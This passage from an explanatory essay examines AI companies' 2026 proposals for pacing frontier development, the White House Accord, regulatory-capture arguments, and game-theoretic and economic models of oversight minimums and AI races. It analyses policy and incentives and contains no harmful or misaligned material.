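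OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately replied that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, as Reece (2026) recorded the same day in *Pacing the frontier*. OpenAI reported in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside organisations by mid-November. These evaluators oversee the developer more than its AI agents, but they could reveal whether anyone at the company is actually watching those agents.

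On November 30 both companies went further. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that even a perfectly well-behaved AI "may also be beyond our control" if people cannot understand it (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

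To set such a limit, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, measured before the later rounds of training. Perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A lower figure is better, and developers often use its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private code kept out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. In natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, as though the model went from choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki's plan would tie progress directly to oversight, because no company would pass the first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete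 milestone.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A cap would give companies a reason to score badly, which is probably easier than the usual gaming of tests to score well. A developer could, for instance, leave the kind of text used in the test out of the training data. Each company also measures its loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results.

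Kaplan also objected that the race would move elsewhere. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Companies that hit a cap there would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss of 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Another index might show a different gap, but such different abilities at almost the same loss are a serious problem for a limit based only on loss.

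Both companies have taken some steps without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. These steps show that some voluntary delays are possible despite competition, but the delays are short and the companies chose their length.

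### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The Accord turns some of these ideas into a common set of voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House announced deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

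The Accord does not bind anyone, so it is not a minimum standard. It could still work as a rough substitute if auditors publish what they find and customers or governments react. It includes several of the companies most likely to undercut one another, which no company's own policy can do. But it does not include Amazon, Microsoft or the Chinese developers, and a company that falls behind has more to gain from leaving than one that is ahead. An auditor with only vague promises to check can approve almost anything, so how much auditors can accomplish will depend on the standards due in January.

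### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

When companies ask for regulation, people may suspect them of wanting to keep competitors out. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in start-ups, wrote in *Politics and the Future* (2023) that large technology companies care more about capturing regulators and preserving their monopolies than about technological progress. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that governments entrench the largest online platforms when they impose public duties that only those platforms can afford. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks why Amodei should help set the pace.

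The accusation of protecting incumbents fits some rules better than others. An audit or a team of resident evaluators costs a large developer about as much as a small one, so it is harder on the small one, though Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A cap on capability has the opposite effect because it holds back the leader while others catch up. An incumbent seeking protection would probably also want a single national rule that no state could exceed, and would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei rejects both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the proposal that federal law be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that AI companies remain liable for carelessness even when they comply.

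The companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence than their essays. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. That is the threat that makes governments compete by loosening their laws. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of what it asked for, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

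A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower California law now in force, which mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to certain federal or European arrangements. Amodei campaigned against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman had given his own money to Leading the Future, a rival group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law.

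The companies disagreed about protective regulation, and some fought rules that they could have afforded more easily than any newcomer. The record suggests that they most readily accept duties they already perform. SB 53 required a kind of document that Anthropic had been publishing since 2023, but Anthropic wanted to narrow the bill that might have stopped a release in advance.

Anthropic now asks for considerably more government oversight than it did in 2024. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in 2026, proposes that the government be able to block dangerous deployments, and in November Amodei extended the proposal to training and internal use. Anthropic's sincerity will be easier to judge when Congress debates a bill that includes this power and the company has to say which amendments it wants.

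### Does a careful company pull others up?

Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom has long been a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safeguard is practical and others copy it. One way this works is through hiring. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value.

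Competitors' actions are better evidence. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. GovAI writes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit for the first wave of frameworks, because the British government was also asking developers for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic's influence is clearer in the case of the evaluators, because Altman cited Amodei's commitment when he promised the same thing.

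Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that the strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which encourages everyone to build powerful AI faster. Competitors copy the speed as well as the safeguards, so if even the best safeguards are inadequate, the world may be worse off. Amodei admits the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

Companies can also lower standards by imitating each other. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to careless rivals, and in 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did. There is no evidence that one copied the other. But once two leading companies have said that their safeguards depend on what competitors do, a third can easily justify doing the same.

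The companies that copied Anthropic's framework and its evaluators already had safety teams and reputations to protect. One capable developer that cares less about either is enough to start a race to the bottom. Amodei now makes much the same argument. He wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that doesn't follow the others' standards could endanger everyone.

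## When two rival firms gain from a binding minimum

After a hockey stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green in 1969, Newsweek described why other professionals still played without helmets. Schelling (1973) opens *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with their reasons. Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One called it "foolish not to wear a helmet" but went without because the others did. He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green that he would wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he did not. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

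Firms that sell AI agents may be in the players' position, with each dropping human oversight while hoping for a law that makes everyone keep it. Or they may be content without one. A small example shows what determines which is the case.

### Two firms and one decision

Two firms sell similar AI agents, and each earns 10 before it pays for oversight. Four invented numbers describe their choice:

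- Oversight costs a firm *c* = 2.
- A firm that drops oversight takes *b* = 3 in profit from a rival that keeps it, because its agent is faster and cheaper.
- Dropping oversight costs the firm *l* = 1 in expected incidents.
- It also costs the rival *e* = 2, because customers who hear of one firm's accident trust the other firm less.

Each cell of the table gives firm A's profit and then firm B's.

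| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 8, 8 | 3, 12 |
| **A drops oversight** | 12, 3 | 7, 7 |

A firm that drops oversight alone earns 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. Its rival pays 2 for oversight and loses 3 in business and 2 in trust, so it earns 10 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 3. If both drop oversight, neither takes business from the other, but each loses 1 from its own incidents and 2 from the other's, so each earns 10 − 1 − 2 = 7.

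Whatever the other firm does, dropping oversight adds 4 to a firm's profit, taking it from 8 to 12 or from 3 to 7. In symbols the gain is *b* + *c* − *l*, so the firms race whenever

b + c > l.

They end at 7 each, although both could have had 8. A law that makes both keep oversight therefore leaves each firm better off by 1. In general, firms like these welcome a common minimum if its cost is smaller than the losses it spares them:

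c < l + e.

The condition above also follows from Schelling's definition of a prisoner's dilemma, in which a choice harms the other player more than it benefits the chooser. Here the harm is *b* + *e* = 5 and the gain is 4, and subtracting *b* from both gives the condition.

The business that firms take from each other drives the race, but it does not appear in that condition because it cancels out once both have dropped oversight. Fierce competition for customers is therefore not enough to make firms want a rule. They must also prefer both keeping oversight to both dropping it.

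Suppose customers mostly blame the firm that had the accident, and *e* is only 0.5. The race continues, since *e* does not affect it, but both firms now earn 8.5 without oversight and 8 with it. They will oppose the rule, so legislators cannot rely on the industry to request it. The public may still need it, because the example has so far left out harm to outsiders. Oversight at one firm costs 2 and saves the two firms 1.5 between them, so it is worth having if its absence would do more than 0.5 of harm to outsiders.

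If courts hold the firms liable for more of the harm, *l* rises. Once it passes 1.5, firms with *e* = 0.5 switch to supporting the minimum. Once it passes 5, neither firm would drop oversight even without a minimum.

### Enforcement, outsiders and unequal costs

A firm that voted for the rule still gains 4 by secretly breaking it. To stop that, the expected penalty must reach *b* + *c* − *l* = 4. A fine of 20 with a 20% chance of detection is just enough. If the chance of detection is only 5%, the fine has to be 80, eight times what the firm earns and probably more than it can pay.

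Weak enforcement is worse for these firms than no rule. With an expected penalty of 3, each firm still earns more by cheating, so both cheat and earn 4 on average instead of the 7 they would earn without the rule. The fines go to the state, so they are not a loss to society. A helmet rule is easy to enforce because everyone in the arena can see who is wearing one. Schelling points out that other choices are invisible or can be concealed. An inspector can confirm that a firm employs a reviewer, but would find it harder to confirm that the reviewer reads anything.

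A rival outside the law's reach can end the two firms' support for the minimum. Suppose this rival has dropped oversight and takes *m* from the payoff of each firm that complies, but nothing from firms that have also dropped oversight. Each of the two firms then gets 8 − *m* under the rule and 7 without it, so both stop supporting the rule once *m* exceeds 1. Anthropic cited the risk of such rivals when it dropped its promise to pause.

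For larger groups, Schelling uses *k* for the number of members who must show restraint before it benefits those who practise it. When shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, *k* depends only on the price of the lighthouse, and free riders do not harm the owners who contribute. In whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained ships can make restraint worthwhile, so the outcome depends on how many ships stay outside. Oversight in the example resembles whaling. If each uncovered rival takes 0.4 from every complying firm, complying is still worthwhile with two such rivals but not with three.

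A firm does best when it is exempt and its rival is bound, which gives it a payoff of 12. A firm can therefore sincerely want a rule and also lobby hard for an exemption that fits its own case.

Oversight also costs some firms more than others. Suppose two firms each earn 7 without the rule. Under the rule, the firm that pays 1 for oversight earns 9, and the firm that pays 4 earns 6. The first gains 2 and will support the rule, while the second loses 1 and will oppose it, even though they have the same customers and the same accidents. The firm with the higher cost may simply be the smaller one. Together they earn 15 under the rule and 14 without it, so the first could in principle compensate the second and still gain, but laws rarely provide for such payments.

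### Keeping oversight without a law

Rivals who meet again and again can sometimes police each other. Suppose each firm keeps oversight as long as the other does, and drops it for good after the other's first lapse. A firm that lapses gains 4 now and then loses 1 in every later period, because it earns 7 instead of 8. If it weights next period's profit at δ, the period after at δ², and so on, those later losses are worth δ / (1 − δ) today. Lapsing doesn't pay if

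δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ 0.8.

An established company that plans a year ahead might well meet that threshold if rivals notice a lapse quickly, since a period lasts until they do. A firm that weights next year's profit at 0.85 would keep its word if rivals noticed within a year. If they took two years, the weight would fall to 0.85², or about 0.72, and the arrangement would collapse. The weight also falls if a firm expects the market to be won or lost soon, which is how some AI developers talk about their market. If *e* is only 0.5, no amount of patience helps, because the firms prefer the outcome without oversight.

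Some standards need a law only to get started. Schelling distinguishes arrangements that must always be enforced from those that sustain themselves once everyone expects them. Suppose customers get used to oversight, so that a firm dropping it alone loses 2 in business rather than gaining 3. The firm would earn 7 instead of 8, so it would have no reason to drop oversight. But if neither firm had oversight, neither would want to go first. Fear of ridicule may likewise keep hockey players from being the first to wear a helmet. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a helmet the league requires. Similarly, if the law requires agents to stop for approval, a seller doesn't have to explain why its agent seems less capable than a competitor's.

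### Less innocent reasons to want a rule

Schelling cautions in a footnote that a group's need for discipline to reach its preferred outcome is "their problem, not necessarily ours", since the group may be racketeers enforcing silence or conspirators organising a monopoly. Firms can likewise gain from a common rule because their customers lose from it.

Firms can also gain from a binding minimum because it hurts their rivals. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might push for a rule that costs it money. Competitors with higher costs sell less, so the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or take a larger share, even if no competitor goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman write that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Even a costly standard is profitable for that firm if it raises the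 price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. For example, if a rule adds 3 to what small rivals spend on serving one more customer, and the market price rises by 2 as a result, the dominant firm gains as long as its average cost rises by less than 2. The price rises most where buyers cannot easily do without the product.

A firm can gain from a rule that makes nobody safer. In the two-firm example, suppose *l* and *e* are zero, so that oversight prevents nothing the firms care about. Without a rule, both earn 10. A rule that costs one firm 1 and the other 4 leaves them with 9 and 6. If the second firm then has to charge more, and 2 of its profit moves to the first, they end with 11 and 4, so the first firm is better off with the rule. An AI company's call for regulation is therefore poor evidence by itself of what the regulation would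 do.

Firms with such motives seldom campaign alone. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, recalls that when he reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist, industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He explains this by comparison with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. The moral group gives politicians a respectable reason to act, and the commercial group supplies money. Yandle (1999) adds, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, that the bootleggers can even leave it to the Baptists to check that the law is enforced.

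Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s is a 1977 change to the US Clean Air Act that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that cleans the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, because the rule removed the main advantage of clean western coal. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, did well from a rule despite the cost of complying. It restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, lumber prices soared, and the company's first-quarter profit rose by 81%.

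According to Yandle, the commercial side cares more about a rule's details than its principle, so the details need scrutiny. He is suspicious of rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, and of rules stricter for newcomers than for existing firms. By that test, a law that prescribed one seller's method of checking AI agents would deserve more suspicion than one that prescribed a result.

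The theory explains who supports a rule, but it can't settle whether the rule is good. Almost any regulation benefits some company, and the Baptists may still be right to support it. In the earlier example, the firm that pays 1 for oversight has a selfish reason to want the minimum, but the minimum also raises the two firms' combined profit and protects outsiders. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an assessment by another economist with long experience in government, finds such alliances everywhere, but finds that the kind of moral argument that wins varies greatly from one administration to the next.

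### Why models of minimum standards disagree

Economists have modeled minimum quality standards since the 1970s, and the models support contradictory advice. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about competition.

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) models a market in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad. All sellers therefore get the same price, which reflects average quality, and the best ones leave because they can earn more elsewhere. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and only sellers below 0.6 remain, average quality is 0.3. A minimum of 0.2 removes the worst sellers and raises the average to 0.4. Buyers will then pay more, which draws some better sellers back. But the minimum also reduces supply. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, a minimum helps most where buyers care a lot about quality and keep buying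 when prices rise, and where quality is cheap to provide.

Leland also warns that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because excluding some sellers raises the price the rest can charge. Metzger, who reworked the model for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees that such markets generally have quality problems but finds that a minimum standard may or may not help. Leland's case for licensing can fail if better sellers have worse alternatives elsewhere. Buyers' ignorance is therefore a reason to consider a minimum standard but does not justify one by itself.

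Leland's sellers are too small to affect one another. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen 1991) instead models rival firms that choose their quality and then their prices, in a market where buyers can see quality. The firms keep their products far apart, one good and one basic, because similar products would force them to cut prices. A minimum standard raises the quality of the basic product. The better firm already met the standard, but it responds by improving its own product too, which is the reverse of compliance targeting. It cannot restore the whole gap, so prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every customer is better off.

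*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) changes one assumption, so that the firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price (Cournot competition). A mild minimum standard then lowers total welfare.

Firms compete less intensely on quantity than on price, so they have less need to differentiate their quality. Two later papers can be compared directly because they assume the same customers and costs. Without regulation, the better firm's quality is about 5.3 times the other's under price competition, according to the figures in Chen and Serfes (2011), *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*. Under quantity competition, it is about 2.8 times the other's, according to the figures in Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*.

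The better firm's response to the minimum also affects the basic firm differently depending on whether they compete on price or quantity. Under price competition, when the better firm improves its product, the two products become less alike, which relieves the pressure on the basic firm's prices. The basic firm then earns more than it did before the law forced it to improve. Under quantity competition, a better rival takes business from the basic firm. Pezzino (2006) explains in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* that both firms' profits then fall by more than customers gain.

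The better firm loses in both versions, so a high-quality company may have reason to oppose a minimum standard. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, likewise find that a minimum raises welfare but lowers the industry's total profit. The firms in the payoff table want the rule because, in that example, oversight drives customers away and accidents damage both firms. Where customers can see oversight and will pay for it, the careful firm profits from having more oversight than its rival, and a minimum narrows that gap.

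Sellers of AI agents partly fit both kinds of competition. They post prices and can sign up a new customer in minutes, as in Ronnen's model. But each agent also needs computing capacity that somebody has to secure in advance, which is closer to Valletti's model.

Valletti's model contains no harm to outsiders, which is a more important limit for oversight. Lambertini and Tampieri add pollution to the model and find that a minimum raises welfare after all if the pollution is harmful enough. The gain in their worked example is only about 0.6%, partly from the industry producing less, because pollution in their model depends on output and not on quality. Oversight is supposed to reduce the harm from each task, so the case for an oversight minimum should be stronger.

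Adding a third firm can reverse the encouraging part of Ronnen's result. Pezzino reports Scarpa's finding that when three firms compete on price, a minimum pushes the middle firm's quality up toward the top firm's. Being the best then becomes less profitable, so the top firm lowers its quality. In Pezzino's own model, where firms compete on quantity, the top firm raises its quality and the middle firm lowers its own. A minimum can therefore reduce the quality of a firm that was well above it, even if no firm treats the minimum as a target.

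All these models also assume that firms obey. Chen and Serfes cite evidence that about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size, often by a wide margin. In their model, an inspector measures quality with some error and fines a firm in proportion to its apparent shortfall. A slightly stricter standard hardly changes the incentives of a firm far below it, which expects a fine anyway, but a firm near the standard has more to fear and improves. Once the standard is strict enough, the better firm therefore improves more than the worse one, which widens the gap between them, and prices rise relative to quality until some customers stop buying.

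## Models of AI races under common rules, and an experiment with people

The models of product quality in the previous section leave out the possibilities that the first company to build the most capable AI may take most of the market and that one company's disaster could ruin the others too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the formal study of such races with *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which shows how the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety. In 2026 economists published several richer models, which differ on the reasons for a common rule and on what it should limit.

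### A safety quota without a speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides once how much of its computing capacity, or compute, to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. One of the three wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all three get nothing.

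The table gives the main results. The two approximate lengths follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Rule | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows to 0.06%, the others are free | 35% at the other two | about 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
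| Common limit on research, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit on research, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The developers race because waiting alone puts each at a disadvantage. Finishing a month later would reduce a developer's expected payoff by 0.25%, and its worse odds of winning the prize would reduce it by another 2.5%. In return, only that developer's third of the danger would fall. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 3 × 2.75%, or 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three wait, so none falls behind and the whole danger falls. A rise of 0.25% is then enough to make the delay worthwhile.

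In symbols, let *V* be the benefit of a month's delay by everyone, *N* the number of developers, *r* the monthly cost of waiting, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. A racing developer waits only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

while a common rule requires only V ≥ r.

A quota for safety research barely changes that calculation. When every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times as much as before, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. The same spending under a common limit on research speed lowers it to 4.1%. Part of the difference arises because developers respond to the quota by going faster. Extra safety research makes speed less dangerous and the reward for arriving early stays the same, so they divert compute from customers until customers have none.

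The rest of the difference comes from time. In the model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and each unit cuts the danger at every later stage by 63%. Five times the spending makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. By the end of the shorter takeoff, the developers have about 2.2 units, compared with 1.5 without the quota. 69 months at the old rate of spending would have given them 5.9 units.

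These figures depend on Gan's assumption that half of the original safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of spending. If spending increased safety knowledge more readily, the quota would do better. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone.

The advantage of a speed limit also depends on how long people are willing to wait. Few legislatures would accept a rule that delayed arrival from 18 months to almost six years. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best common limit lowers the probability to 47%, not far below the 53.6% under the quota. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), studies a single developer with such a deadline. There, moving compute from customers to safety research,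 mostly early on, cuts the probability from 75% to 51%, within a percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also slowed capability research.

Most of the inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would change if competition makes developers race this hard, but it cannot show that competition does so. When the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. When the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers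 give median risks of 5 to 10%, although those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

### One careful developer, and the White House Accord

If only one developer cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from binding all three. The other two still produce most of the danger, and they cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute because they still want to beat each other.

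Even this response is uncertain. Gan sets the prize at three times what each developer is worth without it, which happens to be the threshold at which slight restraint by one developer has no effect on its rivals. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to that restraint by speeding up. A voluntary promise by all three developers would not last either, because each would gain by breaking it.

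By the same reasoning, the White House Accord will not slow the race, because its controls and audits leave each company free to choose its speed. Gan treats the audits as increasing safety effort, so the fall to 53.6% is a rough guide to what very demanding audits could achieve. A fall of 21 points would still be a very large benefit if the figures were right.

The model, however, does not include anyone who watches or stops an AI system. Such oversight can delay capability research because a research agent has to wait for a person's approval, whereas safety research can run in parallel without causing delay. A minimum standard for overseeing research agents would therefore also limit the speed of research. If it capped each reviewer's workload as well, it might slow a race more than a spending quota that cost the same.

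### When firms hold back without a law

In Gan's model, developers choose their speed once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. The model also includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only when at least one firm is above the threshold.

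Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of the threshold as a share of full speed. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, the firms' behaviour depends on whether that risk is below

(1 − g)(α − β),

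above

(1 − g)α,

or somewhere between the two.

In an invented example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The boundaries are then risks of 10% and 20% a year.

- **Below 10%, the firms race.** If both go at full speed instead of keeping to the threshold, each firm's profit grows 10 percentage points a year faster. That outweighs the risk, so both prefer the race.
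- **Between 10% and 20%, they may race or hold back.** Both would rather hold back together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points of growth to avoid a smaller risk, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- **Above 20%, they hold back.** The leader gains by slowing down, at least for a while, even against a rival that never does.

Firms in the middle range would welcome a law most. Like the hockey players, they want the same thing, and each needs some assurance that the other will do it. When the risk is below 10%, firms would oppose the law because they count only their own lost profits. The public might still badly want it, since even a 9% annual risk of disaster is very high.

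The firms' starting point also matters. If they are already far above the threshold, the leader may race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. A rule introduced late may therefore meet more resistance than the same rule would have met earlier.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the example fall to 5% and 10%, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, racing developers go faster when safety research becomes more productive, and lose 26 to 34% of the gain. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a completely safe speed that rises as safety research improves, whereas in Gan's model no speed is completely safe and better research only makes going fast less dangerous.

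That safe speed is also the weakest part of Fudenberg and Koh's model, because both firms in it know exactly where the threshold is and neither can move it by doing safety research. Real developers have no known threshold to follow. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one reason it gave was that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### What rivals can see

A developer can use a new model internally for months before customers or competitors see it. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a delay between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that is supposed to be holding back can race in secret during the delay. With a delay of six months and a threshold that rises at half speed, it builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

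The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot undo the lead. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. The firms race at lower risk regardless of what they can see, and at higher risk they can hold back however long the delay is. At higher risk, each has reason to be careful whether or not the other is.

A law that requires a report only when a model goes on sale would come too late, because a company could already have built its lead. Disclosure has to cover models that a company uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could provide this disclosure. This would make restraint possible but not certain, because two firms that expect each other to race will race no matter how quickly they would notice a change.

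Gan considers a much more drastic kind of openness, in which all three developers publish their capability findings immediately. None can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real publication falls short of this because companies publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals can also read what these companies publish. An evaluator who reports how advanced a company's models are, but not how the company built them, discloses much less.

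### Do more competitors make the race worse?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects spending on safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, spending shifts from safety to speed.

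Gan also finds that developers race harder when there are more of them, and gives two reasons. Each newcomer is another rival to take the prize from, and each developer's restraint reduces the total danger by a smaller share. In the model, two developers spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four developers, these figures rise to 95% and 81%.

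Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. To see how that can happen, take an invented example in which AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it first if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30. On average, the winner gains 7 from AGI, and every firm, including the winner, loses 9 from the catastrophe. A firm without rivals would not build it, because it would expect to lose 2. But if four others are going to build it anyway, a fifth firm expects to lose 9 by staying out and only 7.6 by joining them with an equal chance of winning.

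Such a firm could sincerely ask for a rule that slows everyone down and still race as hard as it can until the rule takes effect. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this is why AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions of dollars in it. A firm that hoped to raise its rivals' costs could give the same warnings.

In the model, when there are few firms, more resources for each can lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms spend part of them on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could raise the risk. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda's suggestion of limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. It also reports that a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

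The case for fewer competitors is weaker under other assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that additional players make everyone less reckless. In its model, all the players perish if their activity passes some unknown limit, and the main danger comes from having two competitors instead of one. Gan's later result also assumes that the industry's resources are fixed. If each newcomer brings its own compute and adds its own fixed risk, Gan finds that developers may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases calculated. A legislator who approved mergers to reduce the risk would therefore be relying on one of several possible sets of assumptions.

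### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI products rather than how fast they do research. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods or spend that period testing it. Tests can give the wrong answer, whereas release shows for certain whether a product is safe. A firm withdraws its product if it turns out to be unsafe. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market when its rival follows.

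That advantage can lead both firms to release early even though their combined earnings would be higher if they waited. This is more likely when their products are similar, because a head start is worth most if both products turn out to be safe. Both are safe more often when they rely on the same methods.

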